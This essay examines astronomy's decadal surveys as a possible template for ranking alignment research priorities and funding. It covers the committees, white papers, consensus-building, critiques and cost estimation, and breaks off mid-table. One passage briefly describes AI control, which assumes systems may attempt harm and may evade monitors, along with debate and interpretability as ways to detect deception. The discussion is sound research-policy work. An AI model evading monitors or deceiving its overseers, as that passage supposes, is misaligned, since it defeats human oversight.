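# Astronomy decadal surveys as a template for setting alignment funding priorities

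## What is a decadal survey, and why consider one for alignment?

A decadal survey is a study, conducted about once every ten years, in which a research community agrees on its priorities for the next decade. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine run these studies. Astronomers finished the first in 1964 and the seventh in 2021, and NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) plan their astronomy spending around the resulting priorities. Several other sciences have copied the format.

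Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than their overseers. Its funders have no comparable list to plan around. The closest equivalents are a 2025 expert survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Singapore Consensus reports of 2025 and 2026. Whether astronomy's method could do better depends on how it works and on its assumptions about the field that uses it.

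### Sponsors, contents and readers

The National Academies are a private institution that government agencies pay for advice. The Academies recruit volunteer experts to write it. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863, and academies of engineering (1964) and medicine (1970) later joined it under the same charter.

Four agencies sponsored the latest astronomy survey, Astro2020: NASA, the NSF, the Department of Energy's Office of High Energy Physics and an Air Force research office. In the preface to the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023), the bound edition of the report, co-chairs Fiona Harrison and Robert Kennicutt explain that they could recommend specific activities only to NASA's Astrophysics Division and the NSF's Division of Astronomical Sciences, each of which has its own budget.

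Before a survey starts, the sponsors and the Academies negotiate a statement of task, which sets out the questions the survey must answer. The statement on the project page of the National Academies' *Decadal Survey on Astronomy and Astrophysics 2020 (Astro2020)* required the committee to describe the state of the field, identify its most compelling questions, and rank the research activities to fund between 2022 and 2032. For each activity, the committee had to consider the scientific case, timing, cost, technical risk, and what other countries and private donors were already doing. It also had to assess the health of the profession and supply decision rules for what to change if budgets, costs or findings differed from those assumed.

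The finished report covers grant programmes, data archives, technology development and training, as well as telescopes and flagships, which are agency-led space missions costing a billion dollars or more. For Astro2020, a survey committee of 20 people decided the final ranking with advice from 13 specialist panels. The panels had read 867 white papers, short documents in which researchers raised a question, project or concern. An outside contractor estimated the cost, schedule and technical risk of many of the larger projects. Recent surveys mostly call this step a cost and technical evaluation (CATE).

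Agencies are the surveys' first readers, but Congress and two White House offices, the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, also use them. According to *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015), a National Academies review of the practice, Congress and these offices want a documented consensus against which to check an agency's plans. In *Prioritizing Science*, his memoir of chairing the survey for the 1990s, the astrophysicist John Bahcall recalls touring Washington before his committee existed to ask what would be useful. Staff at the budget office asked for the technical heritage of each proposed project. The final report included short descriptions of major projects for congressional staff to use when drafting legislation.

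A speaker at a 2012 workshop on the surveys called them a "sword and shield". The National Academies explain that agencies and scientists use a survey as a sword to win approval for the top projects, and later as a shield to defend them against cancellation and groups lobbying for something else.

### Seven surveys since 1964

Astronomers usually call a survey by its chair's surname. *An Overview of Seven Astronomical Decadal Surveys* (Pan and Trimble, 2023) lists all seven and traces what happened to their requests.

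| Year | Chair or co-chairs | Report | One of its leading requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Whitford | *Ground-Based Astronomy: A Ten-Year Program* | A large radio array, eventually the Very Large Array |
| 1972 | Greenstein | *Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 1970s* | Four high-energy observatories in orbit, of which three flew |
| 1982 | Field | *Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 1980s* | An X-ray observatory, in orbit since 1999 as Chandra |
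| 1991 | Bahcall | *The Decade of Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics* | An infrared telescope, later the Spitzer Space Telescope |
| 2001 | McKee and Taylor | *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the New Millennium* | A successor to Hubble, now the James Webb Space Telescope |
| 2010 | Blandford | *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics* | A wide-field infrared telescope, now the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope |
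| 2021 | Harrison and Kennicutt | *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* | A large ultraviolet, optical and infrared space telescope |

In the Whitford survey, a single committee made the case for more ground-based optical and radio telescopes. The Greenstein survey was the first to rank space missions. By the Bahcall survey, the process had grown to 15 panels and some 300 advisers. Pan and Trimble estimate that, of the requests in the first six reports, very roughly a third were operating within fifteen years on mostly federal money, another third were built later or with other funding, and a third were never built.

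Other fields adopted the idea later. Planetary science and solar and space physics each completed a first survey in 2003, and Earth science followed in 2007, by which point every division of NASA's science directorate had one. The National Academies' *Space Science Decadal Surveys* page now lists five disciplines, the fifth being biological and physical sciences in space. The Earth science survey for 2028–2037 accepted white papers until 24 August 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *Decadal Survey for Earth Science and Applications From Space Seeks Input*. For astronomy, the Academies have been setting up a midterm assessment, a review about halfway through the decade of how well the agencies are following the survey. The reviewers may not reopen the scientific priorities, according to the National Academies' *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey*.

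Fields outside space science, including ocean science, nuclear physics, plasma physics and aeronautics, have imitated the decadal survey. The National Academies list these imitations in their 2015 review but do not examine how well they worked. That omission is unfortunate for anyone considering the method for alignment, which has even less in common with space science than those fields do.

### Why astronomers rank their own projects

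Bahcall argues that money is limited, so someone has to choose what to fund. If astronomers don't set priorities, he says, agency and congressional officials will, and they "will do it less well". His committee endorsed about one in ten of the promising initiatives it studied. He says astronomers accepted so many rejections because they preferred their own imperfect judgments to those of administrators in Washington.

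He adds that astronomers who have to convince colleagues in other specialties end up with better projects and wider support for them. He also says that after publication he could get meetings with legislators and budget officials, and a sympathetic hearing, because they knew the profession supported the list.

Bahcall made this argument while defending his own committee's work, and he gives no example of officials choosing worse. The closest he comes is an anecdote. Among moderate-cost projects, his committee's first choice was adaptive optics, which corrects a telescope's image for atmospheric blurring and was by far the cheapest item in the category. When he showed the list to an audience in Princeton, the retired diplomat George Kennan said that in all his dealings with governments he could not remember the least expensive recommendation coming first. This is decent evidence that the astronomers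 weren't ranking projects by budget, but it doesn't show what a competent official would have done with the same advice.

The political argument has more evidence behind it. Steven Squyres, who chaired the 2011 planetary survey, recalls in the National Academies review that deep cuts threatened NASA's planetary budget at about the time the report came out. Planetary scientists rallied around the survey, and Congress restored some of the money. The National Academies also found no widespread dissatisfaction with survey results, and nobody who spoke to the 2015 committee said that a survey's outcome was arbitrary or depended on who happened to serve on it. Most of those people had run, sponsored or used surveys, so they were probably inclined to view them favorably. Still, some complaints might have been expected, because a survey tells most of the field's members that their projects are not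 going ahead.

A survey committee ranks astronomy projects only against each other, a limit that matters for any field copying the model. It has no say in whether the next billion dollars should go to a telescope or to something outside astronomy, and it needs a sponsor that has already decided to fund the field.

### Alignment research and the people who pay for it

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), describes alignment as steering advanced AI systems to act reliably as people intend, without unintentional or harmful behaviour. Researchers pursue that through research agendas. An agenda is a line of work with its own questions, methods and account of how it would reduce risk, and agendas can differ a great deal:

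- **AI control.** Researchers assume that a system may try to do something harmful, and they design monitoring and restrictions that would stop it anyway.
- **Scalable oversight.** Researchers look for ways in which people can supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. In one version, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers study the computations inside a trained model, hoping to read off what it has learned and whether it is deceiving anyone.

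Debate, control and interpretability each depend on different assumptions. Debate fails if a human judge can find a falsehood more persuasive than the truth. Control provides less safety as systems get better at evading their monitors, and interpretability may never give a complete enough picture to rely on. Researchers also disagree about what the field includes. Some treat control as a separate subject, whereas *Our priority research areas*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes it one of two goals for the same fund: stopping systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they may attempt, and designing systems that do not attempt them. An alignment survey's statement of task would need to define the field's boundary before anyone ranked priorities.

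AISI's fund also shows how alignment research is currently funded. Funders mostly issue funding calls, which describe the work they want and publicly invite applications for money to do it. The UK government's grants service advertised *The Alignment Project* as a £15 million global fund, and later contributions raised the total to £27 million. AISI reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals, and announced 60 grants in February 2026. Individual projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The largest typical grant is therefore about a thousandth of the price of a flagship.

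This one fund is backed by most of the kinds of funder that alignment has: governments (Britain, Canada and Australia), philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, some venture capital, and AI companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The AI developers also pay their own staff to do alignment research on models that outsiders may not be able to study. Alignment has no pair of funders equivalent to NASA and the NSF in astronomy.

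These funders lack a good idea of which directions reduce the most risk per dollar, and they are fairly open about it. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". This is a reasonable strategy for one fund, but it is also an admission that funder and field disagree about value. When launching the fund, AISI conceded that many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate, that other areas still need the same level of detail, and that applicants might look at the lists kept by Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Redwood Research. OpenAI told Business Today that it wanted to support work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

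AISI rejected more than nine in ten applicants, about the same rate as Bahcall's committee. But reviewers of a funding call see only the proposals that arrive, and judge them against one funder's stated priorities. A survey committee could compare whole agendas, including any that attract few applicants, and could give governments, companies and philanthropies the same list to work from. Its rankings would still rest on judgment, because there is no agreed way to measure how much risk a grant has removed.

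### Three difficulties

Roger Blandford, who chaired the 2010 astronomy survey, wrote in the National Academies review that discoveries in his field rest on "a secure foundation of interconnected understanding". Alignment is a young field and has no such foundation. One endorser of AISI's fund, in a statement AISI publishes, grants that the goals of alignment are simple to state but that much research remains before anyone can make them concrete. Astronomers also rank projects that engineers can draw and price, while an alignment agenda may consist of three people and an idea. It is unclear whether a committee could judge work at that stage or would only be ranking reputations.

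A decadal survey may also be too slow for alignment. It takes about two years to write and is meant to last ten. The timing is awkward even in astronomy. Scientific American's *U.S. Astronomers Ponder Science Priorities for the 2020s and Beyond* reports that NASA's head of science, Thomas Zurbuchen, would have preferred to delay Astro2020 until the Webb telescope, itself delayed, had flown, but astronomers who wanted to keep to the ten-year schedule prevailed. Galaxies change little in a decade, but AI developers replace their systems every few months, and according to Business Today, OpenAI expects that future breakthroughs may "change the shape of the alignment problem". A ranking of alignment agendas might therefore be out of date by the time funders received it.

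Disagreement may be the hardest of the three. Astronomers quarrel too, and Bahcall notes that in earlier surveys the optical and infrared astronomers had failed to agree, which frustrated attempts to get some of the major facilities they needed. But they were arguing about which instrument to build, whereas alignment researchers disagree about what the danger is, and so about what would count as progress against it. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told Computer Weekly, in *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, that the field needs independent teams "testing different assumptions and approaches". That view favours a portfolio, which divides money among several agendas, over a ranking of them. It is unclear whether people who do not agree on what the problem is could produce either one in a form that a funder could use.

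## How does a survey turn hundreds of proposals into one ranked list?

Panels of specialists narrow the field, and then a survey committee, which has no formula for ranking telescopes, debates the remaining proposals until all its members can accept one order. The process takes 18 to 24 months. The Academies and the agencies may spend another year beforehand deciding which questions the committee has to answer.

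### The steps in order

A survey begins with a statement of task, which the National Academies negotiate with the sponsors, sometimes after consulting leading scientists and the two White House offices that will read the result. The survey's chair does not help write the first draft, because the Academies cannot appoint a chair until the survey formally exists. The statement also limits what the survey covers. The National Academies' *Statement of Task, Additional Guidance, and Panel Descriptions* told the Astro2020 committee not to make recommendations on projects already under construction, such as the Webb telescope. The committee also did not have to rank three space missions already in NASA's plans. At the 2012 workshop on the surveys, Charles Kennel, who later helped oversee the review of the Astro2020 report, said that "everybody will get what they asked for, like it or not". Reviewers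 check the finished report against the statement, so a badly drafted statement misdirects the survey.

Next, the Academies' staff nominate a chair, who works with them on a slate for the rest of the committee. Astronomers and sponsors send in names. SpaceNews reported more than 450 nominations for the 20 places on the Astro2020 committee. Astronomers filled most of the places, but Kennicutt also wanted two or three technical experts who could judge proposed observatories and spacecraft. One place went to Wanda Sigur, a former Lockheed Martin executive.

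The Academies also screen members for conflicts of interest. The astronomer Marcia Rieke writes in *Decadal Surveys*, her 2018 slides on the process, that in astronomy the wish to promote a particular project is usually a more important conflict than money. The 2001 survey checked members' personal finances but was less careful about their institutions' interests. Astro2010, on which Rieke led the work on programmes, was much stricter and lost many knowledgeable people as a result. She thinks project advocates have had much less influence since.

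Surveys involve the wider profession by calling for white papers. The first Astro2020 call closed in March 2019, before the committee had met. According to the American Astronomical Society (2019), contributors had to describe new scientific opportunities, place them in an international context, and say what advances in observation, experiment or theory would realise them by 2030. The call brought in 573 papers, according to the National Academies' public briefing, compared with the 324 that Sky & Telescope had reported for Astro2010. A second call, in July 2019, brought in 294 papers on projects and on the state of the profession. Other counts for the first call differ slightly (Kennicutt spoke of about 590 in June 2019, and the preface to the final report gives 572), but only 573 fits the report's total of 867 for both calls. At least one panel read each paper.

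A panel usually has 10 to 15 members and meets three times. Its members start from the white papers, ask the more promising projects for details, hear some of them present in public, and write a report on what they would support. Meanwhile, an outside contractor estimates the cost of the biggest projects. The survey committee, which normally meets five or six times, takes the panels' reports and ranks projects across the whole field. Only the committee's recommendations are official, but the Academies also publish the panels' reports so that readers can trace how an idea gained or lost support.

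Outside experts then review the draft in confidence. They check that it covers the whole statement of task and stays within it, and that the evidence supports the conclusions. Their job does not include questioning the survey's judgment. The Astro2020 reviewers did not endorse the recommendations and never saw the final draft. Review therefore catches weak arguments but does not give funders an independent assessment of the ranking.

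This usually takes about a month, according to *Some Food for Thought as We Await Release of the Astro2020 Report*, an article by Krafton and Parriott of the American Astronomical Society's policy staff. The Academies then publish the report, along with a short illustrated version for people who won't read the full one. The chair briefs the agencies and Congress, and the committee disbands.

The number of people involved has varied a good deal, partly because of circumstances and the chair's preferences. The figures below come from the Academies' 2015 review, except the last row, which comes from the Astro2020 report.

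| Survey | Committee members | Panels | Working or study groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, Whitford | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1972, Greenstein | 23 | 9 | 3 |
| 1982, Field | 21 | 6 | 7 |
| 1991, Bahcall | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 2001, McKee and Taylor | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| 2010, Blandford | 23 | 9 | 6 |
| 2021, Harrison and Kennicutt | 20 | 13 | A few, formed as needed |

### The survey for the 1990s

Bahcall left an unusually detailed account of how his committee reached its list. He became chair in February 1989 and spent most of the next three months talking to hundreds of astronomers about whom to appoint. He also wrote to the head of every astronomy department in the United States, asking for nominations and for questions the survey should address. He nearly filled a looseleaf notebook with what astronomers told him about their colleagues' judgment and vision, and later disposed of it securely because they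 had spoken in confidence.

The same names kept coming up, and nearly everyone Bahcall asked agreed to serve. Frank Press, president of the National Academy of Sciences, formally appointed them. Bahcall was one of the 15 members, who included two Nobel laureates and two directors of national observatories. He believes he could have found another 15 people with equal scientific credentials, but not 15 whom astronomers respected more, and he calls that respect "our most important asset".

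The committee chose chairs for 15 panels and worked with them to choose about 300 panel members. (Bahcall also lists a working group on astronomy from the Moon, which the Academies don't count.) It divided most of the scientific panels by wavelength or technique, such as radio astronomy or interferometry. Bahcall admits that dividing them by scientific question would have been more logical, but astronomers who used the same instruments shared a viewpoint and found it easier to agree. Agreement was hardest in the divided optical and infrared community, but its panel produced a single set of recommendations under Stephen Strom.

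The members of each panel began by writing essays on the most important issues or projects. After discussing the essays, the panel heard presentations from members and outside experts, and a core group drafted a report. Every member of the survey committee also served as vice-chair of a panel, so the committee could follow ideas as they developed and the panels understood what the committee needed.

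Bahcall wanted every astronomer to have a chance to be heard. In January 1990 nearly 1,000 of them took part in open sessions with all 15 panels at the American Astronomical Society's meeting in Washington. Panel members also canvassed their home departments. Those discussions produced useful ideas and, he says, helped build support for whatever the survey recommended.

The committee narrowed the field over six meetings. It held three straw ballots, non-binding votes that showed where opinion stood, and then concentrated on the projects most likely to matter in the final decision. Before that decision, the panel chairs argued their panels' cases and joined the debate over the merits of all the initiatives. The committee then decided in closed session.

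The committee met in Irvine, California, in July 1990 to rank the proposals. Members had agreed that if they failed, they would reconvene a month later in Washington, the least desirable midsummer location they could think of. Several members proposed that Bahcall draft a ranked list the night before, which the committee would then amend by consensus so that nobody would win or lose a vote. Bahcall doubted that this would work, but he wrote the list by hand.

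The next day the committee started with the categories it was closest to agreeing on and worked towards the harder ones. Each member in turn said what, if anything, should change. By the time everyone had spoken, the answer was obvious, and the committee adopted its priorities unanimously. Bahcall says the tense bargaining that veterans of similar exercises had warned him to expect never happened.

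The committee took 14 months to reach its recommendations, about a year less than planned, and about three more months to write the report. Eighteen referees reviewed the report, and Bahcall answered each comment in writing, a process he found painful. The referees helped sharpen the arguments, but none suggested changing the priorities, even though the committee had turned down about nine in ten of the initiatives it studied.

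This account comes from the chair, who had reason to remember the process as harmonious. His procedure also gave him a lot of power, because once he had drafted a ranking, a project stayed where he had put it unless someone could persuade everyone else to move it. After three straw ballots he knew what the others thought, so his draft was probably close to their collective view. Even so, another chair could have drawn up a somewhat different list from the same ballots and won unanimous approval for it too.

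### The choices behind the list

The committee's most heated debates were over how many categories to have, whether to separate space missions from ground-based telescopes, and whether to rank projects without regard to which agency would pay.

The committee members agreed to judge initiatives on scientific merit alone. Some agency employees tried early on to coach them in political strategy, but stopped when members explained their approach. Bahcall reasoned that astronomers had credibility when they judged science but no special talent for predicting politics. His one piece of advice to later surveys is to "stick to the science," and he credits the decision to do so for the absence of bargaining.

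Astronomers may also have accepted the ranking calmly because, although it was based on merit, it happened to spread the money around. The four large projects on the list were an infrared space telescope, two eight-metre optical and infrared telescopes, and a millimetre-wave radio array. X-ray astronomers already had an observatory on the way from the previous survey. Most of the big groups of astronomers therefore had something to look forward to.

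The committee sorted projects by cost into large, moderate and small, and ranked the projects within each of the first two classes. It therefore didn't have to decide whether a cheap instrument was better science than a major observatory, a comparison that would usually have favored the observatory. It left the small projects to the agencies' own peer review. Ahead of any new project, its highest priority for ground-based astronomy was to restore the equipment and support the people the field already had.

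Bahcall's committee ranked space missions and ground-based telescopes together within each class. Most agency staff had opposed this because they feared that a highly ranked project would stall at one agency and delay another agency's favoured projects. The committee went ahead because it thought budget officials deserved as much guidance as scientists could give, and it also supplied separate space and ground rankings. As far as Bahcall knew, the predicted delays never happened, and he thought the combined ranking made the report more credible in Congress and at the White House budget office. The two most recent surveys nevertheless divided their main recommendations into space and ground.

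The committee also decided that the panels' reports would be advisory. Referees did not review them, and the Academies published them as separate working papers. A panel could therefore argue for its own specialty as hard as it liked, and the committee could reject its advice without rewriting 15 documents to match the final list. Bahcall says this avoided many problems.

### Science first: Astro2010 and Astro2020

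Rieke recalls a feeling among astronomers that the 2001 survey had made its decisions in "smoke-filled rooms". To repair that reputation, the organisers of the next survey, Astro2010, asked for far more material and made it public. More than 170 project teams sent notices of interest, and over 100 responded to a later request for details. Astronomers also sent more than 320 science papers, 69 papers on the state of the profession and about 70 on technology, theory, computing and laboratory work.

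Projects endorsed by an earlier survey but not yet started had to compete again. Supporters of a large X-ray observatory disliked this, but according to Rieke, honouring every earlier endorsement would have committed NASA's astrophysics budget well into the 2020s.

Astro2010 also changed the order of the work, so that panels chose scientific questions before others ranked projects. Five science panels, organised around subjects such as galaxies or planetary systems, each wrote four questions for the decade and picked one or two areas that looked ripe for discovery, for a total of 20 questions and six discovery areas. The science panels then disbanded. Four programme panels, organised by wavelength and technique, ranked the projects in their own fields that could help to answer the questions. The National Academies explain that this separation was meant to stop astronomers from choosing a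 question because a favourite telescope would be good at answering it.

The science panels did not rank their questions against one another, and the National Academies concluded in 2015 that no group could do so for a whole discipline on scientific grounds alone. Managers at NASA had suggested that surveys rank only the science and leave the missions to the agency. In reply, the Academies' reviewers asked whether a mission to Mars is more important than a visit to Jupiter's icy moons, and whether finding Earth-like planets is more interesting than understanding how stars are born. Astronomers cannot settle such questions in the abstract, but they can look at realistic missions and ask where they would make the most progress.

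This is a problem for alignment because its research agendas rarely include anything like a spacecraft design. A committee that compared agendas by the importance of their questions would be attempting the kind of comparison that the Academies think is impossible. It would need another way to judge how much progress the next few years of funding could buy.

According to Rieke, the most important consideration in Astro2010's final ranking was how directly a project addressed the science panels' questions. The others were further scientific returns, value to the astronomical community, usefulness as a precursor, technical readiness, cost, risk and value to the nation. Several of these go beyond science, and she gives no weights for any of them. Her diagram of the last stage has the words "A Miracle Happens" between the panels' reports and the final report. She was presumably joking, but she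 was present for the deliberations, and it is hard to see from outside how the panels' reports led to the final one.

What came out was four short lists, here in the order that Sky & Telescope gives.

| | In space | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 1. Wide-field infrared telescope (now Roman)<br>2. More money for NASA's Explorer line of modest missions<br>3. Gravitational-wave observatory<br>4. X-ray observatory | 1. Large Synoptic Survey Telescope<br>2. More money for mid-scale projects<br>3. Giant optical and infrared telescope<br>4. Gamma-ray telescope array |
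| Medium | 1. Technology for studying Earth-like planets<br>2. Technology for studying the early universe | 1. Submillimetre telescope in Chile |

Four of these eleven items are funds or technology programmes not tied to a single instrument. The committee ranked the extra money for Explorer missions above two observatories estimated to cost $2.4 billion and $5 billion. A survey can therefore recommend funding for work that nobody has proposed yet and rank it against specific projects.

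Astro2020's sponsors expected about 18 committee members and nine panels, but the survey ended up with 20 members and 13 panels, on which 127 people served. According to the National Academies, the organisers added a sixth science panel because research on planets around other stars had grown quickly, as had work that combines light with signals such as gravitational waves. They split the space telescope panel in two to handle the very large number of proposals and white papers in that area. Another new panel covered grants, data, theory and computing. Kennicutt had complained to colleagues in the field that there was sometimes too much fixation on ranking giant projects and too little attention to the work most astronomers did. The thirteenth panel dealt with the state of the profession.

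Astro2020's programme panels told the committee which projects had the best potential to answer the science panels' questions, but did not rank them. In 2010 the corresponding panels had set priorities within their own areas, so in Astro2020 more of the ranking fell to the 20-person committee. Each panel included at least one committee member, who joined its discussions without a formal vote.

The committee had to do most of this work remotely because the pandemic began as the programme panels were finishing. More than 20 all-day video meetings replaced four in-person ones. Members used online voting tools and edited documents together between sessions. The report came out several months late.

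### Hogg's objection

The astronomers Hogg and Schiminovich (2019) criticised the survey in *A better consensus*, which they submitted in response to its call for papers. They accept that a united voice has brought astronomy money and missions, but they object to how panel members are chosen. The Academies take nominations in confidence, so nobody can compare the names that astronomers put forward with the people who end up on a panel. Hogg and Schiminovich want a transparent process, perhaps with elections for some places, and say that many European scientific panels already use ballots. At the least, they want the Academies to publish targets for the mix of career stages, institutions and demographic groups.

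David Hogg and David Schiminovich also argue that permanent confidentiality prevents astronomers from learning how a survey reached its conclusions or noticing what went wrong. In 2009 the Academies invited Hogg to join an Astro2010 study group on computing, on condition that he keep closed discussions confidential. He asked for the restriction to expire at some point, but the Academies refused, so he would not sign and could not serve. He and Schiminovich also mention that astronomers credit the 1972 survey with the Hubble telescope, although its report ranked a large space telescope ninth among its recommendations. It is unclear from this example how much a project's rank matters.

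Hogg and Schiminovich are also concerned about white papers, which they estimate cost many millions of dollars in research time in total. Teams spend weeks on each one without knowing how panels will use it or whether a long list of endorsers makes any difference. Astro2020's panels could not have told them, because the first papers were due before the panels had chairs.

Their most ambitious proposal is to open the finished report to public comment and then have the profession vote on whether to approve it as a whole. Without a vote, they say, the agencies have no direct way of knowing whether astronomers regard the conclusions as a consensus. Mark Sykes, who directs the Planetary Science Institute, similarly said at the time of a June 2019 congressional hearing that he would allow public comment on draft reports.

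The National Academies gave their view of legitimacy in their 2015 review, which calls for a "fair hearing for all comers", meaning that every idea gets an equal opportunity but no guaranteed result. Proposers get this hearing through white papers, public meetings and broadly drawn panels. Those who lose can then read in the published reports why other projects did better.

Astro2020 did fairly well by this standard, since its panels read all the papers and held public sessions. The Astro2020 report marks only five of its 15 panel chairs and co-chairs as members of the National Academy of Sciences, so Hogg and Schiminovich overstate the case when they say that panel chairs effectively have to be members.

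But a fair hearing doesn't settle who gets to decide, which was the two astronomers' main question. The 2015 review has less of an answer to that. It even supports part of their case, because in it the Academies accept that trust depends on a clear understanding of how the committee and panels set priorities. Bahcall's notebook illustrates the problem. His private enquiries produced a committee that astronomers respected, but nobody can now check how he interpreted the answers.

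Confidentiality lets a radio astronomer admit that the infrared project is better, which she might not say in front of her colleagues. Hogg and Schiminovich criticise the surveys but say they are extremely impressed with what the surveys have accomplished. But astronomers had half a century of surveys to judge by. A first alignment survey would have no such record, so its organisers would probably need to adopt more of Hogg and Schiminovich's proposals than the Academies have.

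### What "consensus" means here

The sponsors asked Astro2020 for "a broad consensus among research community stakeholders". In practice, this means that astronomers agree to support the list even if they disagree about which telescope is best.

Krafton and Parriott tell astronomers that not everyone will share the committee's assessment and that it is fine to say so, but they warn against criticizing a higher-ranked project to a politician. Policy makers are always looking for reasons not to spend money, they argue, and can turn the same criticism on the critic's own project. When a flagship is cancelled, Congress doesn't appropriate the money at all, so none of it goes to a rival that the survey left out. An astronomer whose project came second therefore has a selfish reason to defend the one that came first.

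Krafton and Parriott also describe a low rank as a delay, since agencies work down the list as budgets permit. But they admit that the money rarely covers everything, and a project left off the list isn't waiting for funding at all. The Academies acknowledge that vocal minorities sometimes feel a survey has undervalued their science.

Agreement is firmer inside a committee. At Irvine, every member could object to the order, and by the end nobody did. That is good evidence that all 15 found the list acceptable, but not that each would have ranked the proposals the same way. Bahcall thinks another group of experts would have chosen similar priorities if they had also spent a year comparing all the proposals, but no one has tested this by running two committees side by side.

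The evidence that astronomers at large agree with a survey's ranking is mostly that few of them fight it. The vote that Hogg and Schiminovich proposed would have measured support more directly, and they expected the report to win easily. But they did not want votes on individual recommendations, so the vote would have shown only whether astronomers backed the whole package. Alignment researchers could conceivably back a package without first agreeing about the science. They would need to believe, as astronomers do, that a shared list brings in more money than each group could get by lobbying for itself.

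## How does a survey handle wrong cost estimates, budget cuts and new discoveries?

A survey committee ranks projects using estimated costs and budgets that will almost certainly be wrong. Independent cost estimates, decision rules and midterm assessments help keep its list usable anyway. Astro2020 added a step in which NASA spends several years developing a flagship before deciding whether to build it.

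### The Webb telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope is the usual example of what these precautions are meant to prevent. The 2001 survey committee ranked it first among major projects and estimated its cost at about $1 billion. It launched in December 2021, and its cost to NASA, including the first years of operation, is close to $10 billion. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

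The mistake delayed other astronomers' projects. The astrophysicist Martin Elvis calculated in *The Crisis in Astrophysics and Planetary Science* (2016) that Webb, then expected to cost NASA nearly $9 billion, was using up almost 20 years of the agency's money for large astrophysics missions. Astronomers who work in the ultraviolet, X-ray and far-infrared would have to wait until about 2030, at the earliest, for new observatories. The 2001 committee might still have ranked Webb first at ten times the price, but it never got to consider that choice.

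The National Academies cite Webb and the Mars rover Curiosity as missions that cost far more than studies of their immature concepts had suggested. They also blame incentives. Teams rarely budget for things going wrong, presumably because doing so would make them look more expensive than their rivals. Budget cuts can then raise the total cost further by delaying construction.

### Independent cost estimates

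In 2006 the Academies warned that major missions were costing much more than assumed in the surveys, and that this was upsetting the balance between large and small missions. Congress responded in the 2008 NASA Authorization Act by telling the Academies to include independent estimates of lifetime cost and technical readiness in their surveys "wherever possible". Earlier surveys had no process for checking the costs that a mission's advocates supplied, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *CATE Overview* (2016). The Academies hired the corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space projects, and together they devised the CATE process for Astro2010.

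The National Research Council's planetary survey, *Vision and Voyages for Planetary Science in the Decade 2013-2022* (2011), used the method most fully. The survey's panels identified 26 possible missions. Design centres, most of them NASA's, developed the more promising ones in enough detail to estimate their costs, and a panel member joined each design team to represent the science. The committee then sent 13 missions to the Aerospace Corporation.

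The contractor's engineers first assessed technical risk by looking for unproven technology, complicated operations and designs with too little spare mass or power. They increased thin margins in line with how much past spacecraft had grown, and added the price of a bigger rocket if the heavier spacecraft needed one. They estimated hardware costs by comparison with similar hardware NASA had already built, using several cost models so that no single one could bias the estimate. They also checked the schedule against past missions and added the cost of any delay they expected.

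The result was a curve showing the mission's chance of staying within each possible cost. The committee asked for the 70th percentile, the cost that the mission had a 70 per cent chance of staying within. These estimates were usually well above those of the design teams, and the committee used only the higher ones. Pessimism was reasonable, since the National Academies cite a sample of 20 space missions whose costs grew by 56 per cent, and schedules by 38 per cent, between early design and launch.

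A higher price can change a ranking because scientific value depends on what else the money would buy. A mission may be worth flying at $500 million but not at $1 billion. According to the National Academies, cost estimates left only a few viable choices in the 2013 solar and space physics survey and so heavily influenced the final order. A committee can also ask for a cheaper version of a mission, as the planetary committee did when it had the contractor look at less expensive alternatives for at least four of its missions.

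CATE has limits when a mission concept is immature. Engineers usually don't understand what a space mission will cost until they finish its preliminary design, often years after the survey. The contractor also prices one design, and NASA may build a different one. The estimate doesn't allow for scientists who keep adding to a mission's goals, which the planetary committee called "requirements creep".

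A more detailed design makes a cost estimate more accurate, but agency managers may then feel obliged to build that design even when they could reach the same scientific goal for less money. The National Academies therefore suggest that committees describe most projects as reference missions, which show that the science is possible for roughly a certain sum. They also suggest two rounds of costing. Nearly every concept would get a quick estimate, accurate to within a factor of two or three, and only the serious contenders would get a full evaluation. Without the quick round, a committee may drop a good idea because nobody had time to study it.

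The method also depends on similar finished projects for comparison, which would be hard to find for most alignment agendas. This was a problem even for ground-based telescopes, with which the Aerospace Corporation had little experience. The National Academies report that the corporation's 2010 analyses of these telescopes still held up well, and that it roughly predicted the cost growth of two giant ones. For Astro2020, the corporation used a revised version called TRACE (technical, risk and cost evaluation), which the National Academies describe as giving broad guidance on likely cost and schedule ranges, not definitive estimates.

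### The 2011 rules for Mars and Europa

A committee with perfect cost estimates still wouldn't know how much money there will be. Committees plan around agency projections, but the White House keeps the next budget secret until its release, and the committee keeps its recommendations secret until the report is out. Planetary scientists could therefore spend two years fitting a programme to a budget that had already changed. The National Academies found that agency science budgets can change by up to 20 per cent within a few years.

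Committees have been reluctant to plan for the worst-case budget because they feared the government would give them exactly that. The National Academies propose basing the main plan on an agency's average budget over several past years, and adding one alternative plan for growth and another for decline. Colleen Hartman had suggested something similar at the 2012 workshop, calling the better and worse budgets "heavenly" and "evil".

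The planetary committee wrote one programme for the budget NASA expected and a larger one in case the budget increased. It also set decision rules for each of its five candidate flagships. The costs below are the contractor's estimates of NASA's share, in 2015 dollars.

| Priority | Mission | Estimated cost | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
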